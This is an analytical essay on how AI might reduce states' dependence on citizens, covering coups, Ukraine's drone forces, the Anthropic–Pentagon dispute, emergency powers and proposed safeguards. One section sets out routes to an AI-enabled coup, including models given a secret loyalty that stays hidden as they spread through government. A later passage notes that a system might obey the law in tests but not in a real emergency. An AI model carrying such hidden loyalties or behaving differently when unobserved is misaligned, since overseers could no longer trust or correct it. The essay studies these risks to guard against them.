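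Countries without their own AI industries might instead receive AI from a powerful ally and, like the Cold War client states Tilly described, concede less to their own people. A country that rented its AI would answer partly to its supplier, which could switch the systems off.

If machines can do their jobs, ordinary soldiers and workers are therefore unlikely to be the main holders of the scarce input. Some power might pass to owners and some to expert staff, whose shortage von Knebel considers an important limit on AI development today. Power could also stay with the government, which has its own police and courts. Owners or expert staff could still restrain the government, but they would not necessarily represent the public. For example, lenders to the British government after 1688 helped limit royal power, but most British adults could not vote until 1918.

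### Seizing power without winning a competition

A small group could also use AI to seize power deliberately, a danger that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coup leaders have always needed other people's cooperation, and have often failed without it. During the August 1991 coup in Moscow, for example, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

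Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which might remain hidden as the models spread through the government and the army. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

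A coup does not require selection between states, because the plotters would need only to overcome opposition at home. It could succeed in a country that was winning every economic and military competition, and the new regime might be less efficient than the old one. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, requires no plot, because each ministry or company could replace people with AI for ordinary reasons such as saving money.

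A crisis could help coup plotters by giving them an excuse to deploy military AI before anyone had checked whose orders it would follow. It could also concentrate access to the best systems among a few officials and executives. Competition might then lead neighboring governments to copy the new regime or, out of fear, give their own leaders similar powers. But the coup itself would depend on control of particular systems, and the history of state formation is little help in judging how likely that is.

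### Whether armies can do without people

Critics doubt that military AI will work as well as this argument assumes. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that AI succeeds in business because companies have plenty of data about recurring situations and can agree on what they want the system to achieve. These conditions are scarcest where armies would most like to use AI, because wars are rare, enemies deliberately do the unexpected, and governments argue about what they are fighting for.

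Lindsay's main historical example is the American missile defense program of the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel for the program because engineers could never test its software under realistic conditions. Military software usually became reliable only after people repaired it in the field. During the Vietnam War, for example, programmers left notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A nuclear war that lasted 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

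Lindsay expects AI to be most useful in supply, administration and intelligence analysis, where the work is more routine. Armies would need more people to maintain the data, fix failures and decide what to do with the results. Their enemies would corrupt the data or move the fighting to places where the AI had no experience. Lindsay concludes that AI would make armies more dependent on people.

Lindsay's argument is a strong warning against expecting robots to win a war quickly, but parts of it are dated. Lindsay was writing about systems that predict missing information from past data, and described artificial general intelligence as science fiction. Developers have since built agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A system that can adapt to a new problem depends less on past examples of it, though better AI still cannot settle a disagreement about what a war is for.

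Even if Lindsay is right, ordinary people might not benefit. An army that needs 50,000 engineers and analysts still depends on people, but very few of them. Lindsay also thinks AI is well suited to censorship and surveillance, because an authoritarian government has plenty of data about its citizens and can agree on its main goal of staying in power. The argument that AI reduces a ruler's need for people is therefore stronger for the secret police than for the army.

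Another objection is that machines may defeat an army but cannot govern a hostile population. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives a rule of thumb of at least 20 troops or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. In a country of 40 million people, that is 800,000. Even if AI cut the requirement by nine tenths, an occupier would still need 80,000. A government could face the same difficulty at home if large protests forced it to police its own cities in much the same way. Rulers would then still need enough people to regard them as legitimate.

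However, an occupier might no longer want a working population. A conqueror who needed taxpayers would have to win some cooperation, while one who wanted mines, power plants and data centers could guard those sites and ignore everyone else. The sites would still need roads, water and power lines, which a hostile population could sabotage. A ruler could prevent this by expelling or killing the inhabitants, so the difficulty of occupation protects people only if rulers are unwilling to do that.

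People might also gain weapons of their own. Von Knebel mentions a forecast that autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades. Rulers would then have a new reason to keep the public satisfied, but terrorists and criminals would have the same weapons.

### Whether institutions would slow the change

Some critics expect AI to become very capable but think its effects will arrive slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative but argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace more than technical progress will. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

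A related criticism is that governments cannot do without officials as easily as the argument assumes. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy".

If these critics are right, gradual disempowerment will take longer, and people will have more time to respond. Their argument is weaker against the fourth premise, because in a crisis governments remove some of the ordinary obstacles. Suppose a ministry wants to automate an office and needs 6 months to build the system, 12 months for tests and legal review, and 6 months to reorganize the staff.

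| | Months needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary procedure | 24 |
| AI does all the building | 18 |
| An emergency order waives the review | 12 |
| Both | 6 |

In this example, AI alone saves much less time than the emergency order, which supports the view that institutions set the pace. It also suggests why a crisis could matter so much, since a government can remove the longest delay by decree.

The last six months would remain, because people can't learn a new way of working by decree. Britain could pass a conscription law in a day, but employers had to learn how to run Pay As You Earn, and Germany's new arms factories of 1916 lacked coal and workers. A government that rushed to automate in an emergency could fail in the same way, and by then it might have dismissed the people who knew how to do the work by hand.

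Governments seem most likely to make the change quickly where they already use AI and have the data centers, power and staff to expand its use. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is stronger for offices that have barely started using AI, which would need far more than an emergency order.

### Whether democracies would gain too

Boix is more optimistic about rich democracies. AI should make them wealthier, partly because companies would have less reason to put automated factories in countries with cheap labor. None of the 69 democracies that became dictatorships between 1800 and 2007 had an income per person above $10,000 in 1996 dollars. Boix suggests that wealth makes people more willing to accept losing an election, since the rich can afford higher taxes and fewer people are desperate.

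Elections also help democracies adjust. If AI harms a large group of voters, politicians who want to keep their seats have a reason to pay for retraining, redistribute income or even restrict the technology. Dictators have no such incentive, especially if the change does not hurt their own supporters. On this view, AI could widen existing differences, with strong democracies coping and weaker ones becoming more fragile.

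These are good reasons to doubt that AI would favor dictatorships everywhere. But every rich democracy in Boix's data needed most of its people to work, so their record cannot show whether wealth would protect democracy without that need. Wealth is also not a complete protection. In 2020 the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, reclassified Hungary as an electoral autocracy, although its income was well above Boix's threshold.

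Boix also recognizes that elections can correct problems only if politicians still answer to voters. In the United States, the richest 0.01 percent of households provided 10 to 15 percent of campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40 percent in 2012. Companies that own AI could likewise contribute their profits to campaigns. If they needed only a small part of the workforce, they would have less reason to support spending on everyone else's education.

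Crises are the most serious problem for this view, because Boix expects elections to work as a remedy only if the shock is "not too abrupt or large". Voters and politicians need time to see that a policy has failed and replace it. An economic collapse or a war could do its damage between two elections, or give a government grounds to postpone the next one. Wealth may not help much by then. Vanessa Boese and colleagues, cited by von Knebel, found that economic development makes democracies less likely to start sliding toward autocracy but does not help them once the slide has begun. They also found that only about a fifth of democracies that start to slide avoid a breakdown.

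## How governments have changed under AI-related pressure since 2022

The war in Ukraine is the closest thing so far to a test of whether machines can reduce a state's need for its people. Ukraine has been fighting for survival against a much larger country since February 2022, and drones and robots do more of the work each year. Other governments have faced milder pressure from AI, such as a dispute with a supplier or a wave of cyberattacks. A government under such pressure may change the form of the state or only adopt a new policy for existing institutions to carry out.

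### Robots and soldiers in Ukraine

In 2024 Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Ground robots became common later, but their use grew quickly. Francis Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reports that they completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. Most of the robots carried supplies, because Russian drones had made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles.

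Some robots also fight. Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* describes a Ukrainian attack with 28 armed robots, though the account comes from the Russian side. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces say they struck more than 50,000 Russian soldiers in the autumn of 2026, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026), but outsiders cannot easily check this count. Humans still operate most of these machines, so they are better evidence about automation in general than about AI.

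The army has also changed how it distributes equipment. When a robot completes a mission, its unit records the result in Delta, the software that gives Ukrainian forces a shared picture of the battlefield. The unit then earns "e-points", which it can spend on equipment in an online store called the Brave1 Marketplace. Units can therefore choose some of their equipment, and those with the most recorded successes can buy more. This changes how Ukraine organizes force, but not where the money and soldiers come from. It may also favor units whose work is easy to count.

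Russia has built a similar branch, its own Unmanned Systems Forces, and was expanding it by November 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026). Copying the branch took about two years, which is fast, although a new military branch is fairly easy to copy.

Ukraine still needs soldiers despite its use of robots. Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) reports that in some places no more than 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometers of the front, and that machines are replacing infantry in many cases. But analysts estimated that the army was still short of about 300,000 people. Officials cited in *Ukraine’s mobilisation crisis* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, said the average brigade had only 40 to 60 percent of its authorized strength. The government planned to call up about 30,000 people a month.

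Ukraine still needed soldiers even though it used robots. The law set no limit on how long soldiers had to serve, even for those who had served since 2022. In December 2026 the government decided that tens of thousands of companies would lose the status that protects their staff from the draft (Zoria, 2026, *Thousands of Ukrainian workers to lose deferments*). The robots seem to have made up for part of the shortage of soldiers, and without them Ukraine might have needed an even larger army.

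### What the shortage of soldiers gave Ukrainians

Many Ukrainians have avoided military service rather than bargain with the state. In January 2026, Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that about 2 million men were evading the draft and about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. Relations between the public and the draft offices have worsened, according to OSW's figures.

| Year | Violent incidents against recruiters | Complaints about draft offices |
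|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 18 |
| 2023 | 38 | 514 |
| 2024 | 118 | 3,312 |
| 2025 | 341 | 6,127 |

Some of the increase may reflect a larger draft and greater awareness of how to complain. The situation also improved somewhat in 2026, when the army tied its call-up plans to the number of recruits it could train. Rakurs's *Mobilization in Ukraine*, a Russian-language report, says complaints fell by 29 percent, although the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, was still dissatisfied. In November a crowd had clashed with police and National Guard troops near Kyiv over claims that recruiters were holding and torturing men in a private house, as Kushnir describes in *Ukrainians, Riot Police Clash In Latest Fight Over Recruitment Tactics, Military Morale*.

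Draft evaders resemble the Russian peasants who withheld their grain in the First World War, since they deprive the state of something it needs without negotiating as a group. But their refusal has pressured the government to offer better terms. In June 2026 Fedorov introduced contracts of 6 to 24 months, followed by at least six months' protection from another call-up. By October only about 8,600 people had signed, roughly 1 percent of an army of about 900,000. Rannou (2026), in *Military Ombudsman's Office proposes points-based system for gradual discharge of service members*, notes that the contracts give long-serving troops little special treatment and are still a pilot project that could end.

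The Military Ombudsman's Office has proposed a more general right to leave. Soldiers would earn one point for each month of combat missions and 0.2 for each month outside the combat zone, and would qualify for discharge at 12 points. That would take one year of constant combat missions or five years away from the combat zone. The ombudsman, Olha Reshetylova, warned that releasing many experienced soldiers at once would be a "devastating blow" to the country's defense. Although the state needs serving soldiers most, they are in a weak position because they cannot legally leave and the government is afraid to let them go.

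Young civilians have had more success. President Volodymyr Zelensky waited ten months to sign a law that lowered the draft age from 27 to 25, and has not lowered it further. OSW notes that people aged 18 to 39 made up 52 percent of Zelensky's voters in the first round of the 2019 election. In July 2025 young people protested against limits on the independence of anti-corruption agencies, and the government quickly withdrew them. It also began to let men aged 18 to 22 travel abroad. Martial law has prevented national elections since 2022, but the prospect of an election still seems to restrain the president. Ukraine also has few people in their early twenties and one of the world's lowest birth rates, which is another reason to spare young people from the draft.

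Private suppliers have gained some bargaining power too. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend the Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine could not force an American company to comply and had no comparable alternative. The Ukrainian government also widened the rules that let defense technology companies protect their staff from the draft, according to EY's *Changes in the regulation of reservation of employees liable for military service*. This gave engineers an advantage that infantry soldiers lacked. The December 2026 decision shows that the government can also withdraw this protection when it needs more soldiers.

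The way Ukraine pays for the war also limits what its people can demand. Foreign governments cover much of its civilian budget, and Zelensky looked to the West to pay for higher military wages too. Hungary was blocking that money in the spring of 2026. Ukraine depends partly on allies instead of its own taxpayers, like the client states Tilly described, but unlike many of them it still has to persuade its people to fight.

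Other European governments do not seem to expect machines to replace soldiers soon. Latvia brought back conscription in 2024, Croatia's parliament voted to do the same in October 2025, and Denmark extended its draft to women that year. Since January 2026 German men have had to answer a questionnaire about military service when they turn 18, but service remains voluntary unless parliament decides otherwise. Germany wants about 260,000 active soldiers by 2035, or 0.3 percent of its population. West Germany had nearly half a million in the 1980s, or about 0.8 percent. Even a revived draft would give far fewer people the bargaining power that came with a mass army.

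### The Department of War's ultimatum

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only leading AI model available in classified settings in the United States, according to the Center for American Progress, a policy institute. Anthropic allowed military use except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

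On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. He threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private industry, or to declare the company a supply chain risk. The threats implied that Claude was both essential to national security and a danger to it. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the law was ambiguous and that how much it could achieve depended on exactly what the government demanded.

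Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation. An analysis by the law firm Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), explains that the department used two separate laws. Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

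| Law | Court | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of the armed forces code | Federal district court in Northern California | Suspended the designation in March and set it aside in August |
| Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it 2–1 in September |

California judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing it. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The appeals court, applying a broader law, decided that Anthropic's motives did not matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time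 it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old one forever. An AI developer can therefore keep more influence over its product than an arms maker has over a shell it has sold.

The appeals court's refusal in April to suspend the designation fits the idea that crises weaken vetoes. The United States was then fighting Iran, and the court was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", as Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. But the courts kept reviewing the government's decisions. After the California injunction, the federal purchasing agency made Anthropic's products available to civilian agencies again.

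Neither side could force the other to accept its terms. Anthropic kept its limits but lost its military contracts, and told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in business. The department avoided the limits but allowed itself up to six months to replace Claude. Anthropic's control of a scarce input let it refuse a demand, but not decide how the military would use AI. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the next supplier would have to agree to the government's terms or risk the same label.

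This was mainly a change of policy, because the government used existing laws and had to defend itself in court. It could become a larger change if the ruling stands and other suppliers stop setting limits. Seventeen former officials warned that the ruling would threaten all defense contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably will.

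The dispute also shows that a company can restrain a government without representing the public. Anthropic's limits would have protected Americans from one kind of surveillance, but the company wrote them itself, and voters could not have stopped it from dropping them.

### New bodies and rules in Washington and Beijing

The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4, 2026, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. A task force can coordinate existing agencies without changing what the state can do. Britain's wartime Ministry of Munitions, which had its own factories and power over private firms, was a much larger change. The American task force would begin to resemble it only if Congress gave it a large budget and similar powers.

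China's government has also worked mainly through existing institutions. On October 16 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. It also exempts technology developers have already made public. On November 3 the economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng.

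China has controlled technology exports for more than twenty years, so the draft extends an existing power to new products. It could still shift power from AI companies to the government, because a company that needs a license to deploy its best model overseas is less free to leave and so has less bargaining power. The effect will depend on the final list and on how often officials refuse licenses.

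### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026 gave several governments a reason to act quickly. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com. That is more than seven times the daily rate in the spring. Many of the attacks probably involved AI, but the count does not separate them from the rest.

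Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September but said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen, according to CyberScoop. On December 5, the FBI warned that attackers were using AI against critical infrastructure worldwide, Newsweek reported. Such warnings and advice do not change how the state is organized.

Some larger changes in cybersecurity law began before the attacks. Japan passed a law in May 2025 that lets the government monitor some internet traffic and disable servers that attackers are using. In November 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would let ministers order essential services to take security measures. The attacks may lead governments to use such powers sooner, much as governments in earlier emergencies tended to adopt reforms already proposed. In the United States, by contrast,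 the Trump administration had cut the staff of the main civilian cybersecurity agency by about a third in 2025.

The attacks are only a weak test of how a crisis would change governments, because they did not threaten any of these governments' survival. They do show that AI can cause a sudden increase in harm without a government immediately claiming sweeping new powers.

### Officials and taxes

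There is little sign so far that AI has replaced officials in large numbers. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. If they were right, they saved about 6 percent of their working time, or the work of about 1,200 people. But people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and AI has improved a great deal since then. The trial did not show whether the government could manage with fewer staff.

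The number of officials can also fall for reasons other than AI. The US federal civilian workforce shrank by about a tenth in 2025, mainly because the Trump administration offered employees incentives to resign, dismissed others and restricted hiring. The decision to cut staff was political, though AI may have helped some offices cope.

Ordinary software can already remove officials from routine decisions. In November 2025, Ukraine began automatically extending more than 600,000 draft deferments, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Applying for, processing, and extending deferments*. This saved people a trip to the draft office and gave officials fewer chances to demand bribes. The same records could also help the state find people who are avoiding service, so automation can protect people from officials while strengthening the state's control over them.

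In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement. The official decree made Rama responsible for the system, so a person kept legal authority. The appointment would matter more if officials routinely accepted the system's decisions without being able to explain or reverse them.

Tax data also show little change in whom governments depend on. In the 2025 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, while corporate income tax supplied less than a tenth. The first figure overstates the contribution of wages because some of the individual income tax came from investments, including shares in AI companies.

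The US government has also begun to acquire capital, as Goldscheid wanted the Austrian state to do after the First World War. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. That is less than 0.2 percent of a year's federal revenue. A government would need thousands of times as much capital for the returns to replace the taxes people pay.

### What would count as an early sign

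A very fast change in government can be visible within a few years. Britain's government spending grew several times over as a share of national income between 1913 and 1916, and the figures on AI in government show no change close to that size. But a few years is too short to tell whether a change will last, or whether states that adopt it will do better than their rivals. Military and intelligence agencies also keep much of their use of AI secret, so published data may omit the most important changes.

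The table lists some signs that would be more informative than a new task force or strategy, along with other explanations that researchers would have to rule out.

| Part of the state | Possible early sign | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Taxes on wages fall as a share of revenue for several years while income from AI replaces them | A recession, a tax cut or a stock market boom |
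| Armed force | A government drafts fewer people while fighting as hard as before | Draft evasion, foreign troops or a shortage of money |
| Administration | A ministry automates an office and can no longer do the work without AI | Budget cuts or staff leaving for better pay |
| Decisions | Emergency powers over AI companies outlast the emergency and acquire permanent staff | A separate threat that continues |

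The most important sign to watch is whether a government at war can do without unwilling soldiers, and Ukraine could provide an early example. If robots took over enough of the fighting for Ukraine to release soldiers and reduce the draft, many people would be safer, but the state would have one less reason to listen to them. If parliament instead gave soldiers a fixed term of service while the army was still short of people, that would suggest being hard to replace still gives people some influence over the state.

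## Keeping human influence through an emergency

Emergencies threaten explicit influence first, because a government can postpone an election in a day but needs years to replace its soldiers and workers. Evidence on how governments have used emergency powers, and how often they gave them up, can help us judge proposals to protect both kinds of influence.

### What emergency rule does to democracies

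*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 percent. Both are relative increases, so if a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, a 75 percent increase would make that chance 3.5 percent under a state of emergency.

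In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), the two researchers used 54 cases of substantial democratic erosion or breakdown identified by country experts, and allowed for differences in economic development and inequality. When serious decline coincided with an emergency, 86 percent of the democracies eventually collapsed. After a failed coup in Turkey in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdogan gained the power to issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil society groups.

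These figures do not prove that emergencies cause the decline. A president who already wants to rule alone has a good reason to declare an emergency, and a coup attempt endangers a democracy whether or not the government declares one. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse.

Natural disasters avoid part of this problem because governments don't choose to have them. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that basic rights suffered more where governments could declare an emergency more easily. In disasters of similar severity, more people also died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. However, countries with permissive constitutions may also differ in other ways.

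Most governments at least stay within the law. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful, about one in seven. Many also give their powers back. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, found that a fair share of countries quickly restored civil liberties to their earlier level, though this took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power.

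The Covid-19 pandemic tested nearly every government at once. Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, found that of the 144 countries they examined in 2020, 51 had imposed emergency measures without a time limit and 29 had severely weakened the legislature's ability to hold the executive to account. But Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic Backsliding*, found that the number of countries with major violations of democratic standards fell from 37 in spring 2020 to 19 a year later. Elections also recovered. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule.

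This is encouraging, but lockdowns were expensive and unpopular, so governments had good reasons to end them. A government that automated its tax office in an emergency might save money every year by keeping the new system.

Courts helped in some countries. In Lesotho, the prime minister closed parliament in March 2020, and it reopened after the High Court ruled the closure illegal. In El Salvador, courts ruled three times against arbitrary detentions under President Nayib Bukele, but he defied them and orchestrated a purge of the judges in May 2021.

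### Emergency powers that expire

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman wants emergency powers to lapse unless ever larger majorities vote to keep them. Under the scheme in *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004), the executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not in session. After that, it would need the following support.

| Period | Votes needed to continue | Share of legislators who could end the emergency |
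|---|---|---|
| First two or three months | A majority | Half |
| Next two months | 60 percent | Just over 40 percent |
| Next two months | 70 percent | Just over 30 percent |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent | Just over 20 percent |

The rule is meant to stop temporary powers from becoming permanent. A president who expects to need the opposition's votes in a few months has a reason to use the powers carefully. Legislators who voted for the emergency at first can later oppose it without looking weak.

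American law does almost the opposite. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can renew an emergency every year, and to end it Congress has to pass a resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued. Under Ackerman's rule it would have expired because it lacked majority support.

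Time limits on emergency power worked in ancient Rome for about three hundred years. In that time the Romans appointed some ninety dictators to deal with emergencies, and none stayed beyond the six-month limit. The consuls who appointed a dictator could not choose themselves, and the dictator depended on the Senate for money. In the first century BC, Sulla and Julius Caesar took the title without a six-month limit, backed by armies personally loyal to them. A ruler with an army of obedient machines would be in a similar position.

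Under such a rule, a government could lose powers it still needs. Ackerman designed the rule for occasional terrorist attacks and doubts that any legal structure could protect liberty if attacks became too frequent. In 2025 Ukraine's parliament extended martial law with about 320 votes, or 71 percent of its 450 seats. A rule requiring 80 percent of all seats, many of which are vacant, would have ended martial law in the middle of an invasion. Germany's separate rules for an armed attack would avoid this problem, but months of AI-enabled cyberattacks would be hard to classify as either war or peace.

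A government might also ignore a demanding rule. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. Permissive rules don't guarantee lawful behavior either. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful government behavior during the pandemic was more common in countries with permissive rules, in democracies, and in countries with a stronger rule of law. Democratic governments may have broken the law more because they face more legal limits.

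Leaders can also rule by decree without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute says India's government under Narendra Modi used formal emergency powers and also issued numerous presidential orders that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. An expiry date on formal emergencies would not have affected those orders. An expiry date also can't bring back a ministry's staff if the government dismissed them during the emergency and nobody else knows how to do their work.

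### AI that obeys the law

If AI systems replace government officials, the government could require those systems to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, which it defines as systems that perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. The agents would have legal duties but not the rights of a person. An agent working for the government would have to refuse an illegal order, even from the president, much as soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful commands.

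Requiring government AI systems to refuse illegal orders would directly block one route to an AI-enabled coup, in which a leader replaces officials with systems that obey only that leader. The requirement need not hinder an army much in a war, because the law already allows armies to attack enemy forces. The main drawback would be delays and mistaken refusals when the law was unclear. A government could reduce the danger by applying the strictest rules to AI that polices its own citizens.

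However, an AI that obeys the law would also obey a harmful law. Erdogan's decrees had legal force, and more than six in seven of the emergencies that Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali studied were lawful. Law-following AI would therefore work best alongside limits on who can change the law in an emergency. Somebody also has to tell the AI which laws are in force, and a leader who controlled that information could get around the safeguard.

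Law-following AI is also unproven. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them power. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a precedent in Spanish law for giving duties to something that is not a legal person, but doubts that developers can make legal obedience last. A system might behave lawfully in tests but not in a real emergency. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which has 32 contributors, calls law-following AI only a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

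### Keeping people in important posts

Another way to prevent blind obedience is to keep people in posts where they can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions. Such laws would preserve some of the state's need for people, but only if the work stopped when they refused. Even then, an official who approves hundreds of AI decisions an hour would have little influence over any of them.

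The number of people matters as well. Suppose an illegal order needs everyone's approval, and each person independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. Ten people will all go along with it about 60 percent of the time, but a hundred will do so less than 1 percent of the time. In practice people influence one another, so whole units often obey or refuse together, as the Soviet special forces did in Moscow in 1991. But a coup that needs thousands of people is still riskier than one that needs ten.

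Keeping people in government posts takes money and time. Missile defense decisions are too urgent for a committee, but a few hours' delay rarely matters when the government wants to detain a citizen or call up conscripts. A government could therefore automate its air defenses and still leave arrests to human police officers. It could also keep enough trained staff to run essential offices without AI, much as armies keep reserves. Having those staff would make it possible to end an emergency system, and would help if the AI failed.

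Turkey's mass dismissals show how a determined government can defeat this safeguard by filling the posts with loyalists. The rules for appointing and dismissing people therefore matter as much as the number of posts.

### Who receives the income from AI

Jobs kept for humans would give influence to the people who held them, but most people might not have one. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing income from AI more heavily to support people and to subsidize human work in important sectors. The drawback, as they recognize, is that people who live on this support depend on the government.

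Broad ownership might avoid some of this dependence. A person who owns shares in AI companies has a legal claim to the income, whereas a benefit depends on each year's budget. But a claim can be weak without strong legal protection. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. During a budget crisis in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut.

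Even secure property might not preserve people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs. In a war, a government might also take shareholders' property, and they could do little about it.

If people had claims on AI income and spent that income on themselves, less money would be left for weapons. The government could recover some of that money by taxing the income more heavily during a war, but the tax would need a firm end date. Ownership is therefore better at protecting people from poverty than at giving them a veto over what the state does.

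### Agreements between rivals

All these measures are easier for a state to maintain if its rivals adopt them too. In an earlier example, a state that kept spending on its people after automation had 85 units left for war, while a rival that spent nothing on its people had 100. The table shows how the first state's chance of winning depends on what each side does.

| | Rival keeps spending on its people | Rival stops |
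|---|---|---|
| State keeps spending on its people | 50% | 38% |
| State stops | 62% | 50% |

Each government improves its own chances by stopping this spending, whatever the other does. But if both stop, neither gains an advantage over the other, and people in both countries are worse off. An agreement to keep spending would not reduce either side's chance of beating the other, though both might fall behind a third country that had not signed.

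Cheating on an agreement between states can be hard to detect. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to on-site inspections and destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons program after joining it. An agreement about AI could resemble either treaty. Inspectors can count data centers and armed robots, but they cannot easily tell whether a human commander makes the decisions or only approves what the software recommends.

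Rival states have already agreed, at least in words, to keep humans in one role. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no way to check compliance, but both countries have a strong interest in avoiding an accidental nuclear war. Agreements to keep human judges or tax officials would be harder to reach, because a government gains less from knowing that its rival has kept them.

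### Measuring and slowing the loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how much influence people are losing. In the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of output separately from the shares of labor and capital, and measuring what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make. In politics, researchers could track how complex laws have become and how much AI is involved in courts, policymaking and the security services. These measurements would cost little, but rivals could learn something about a country's defenses if they were published.

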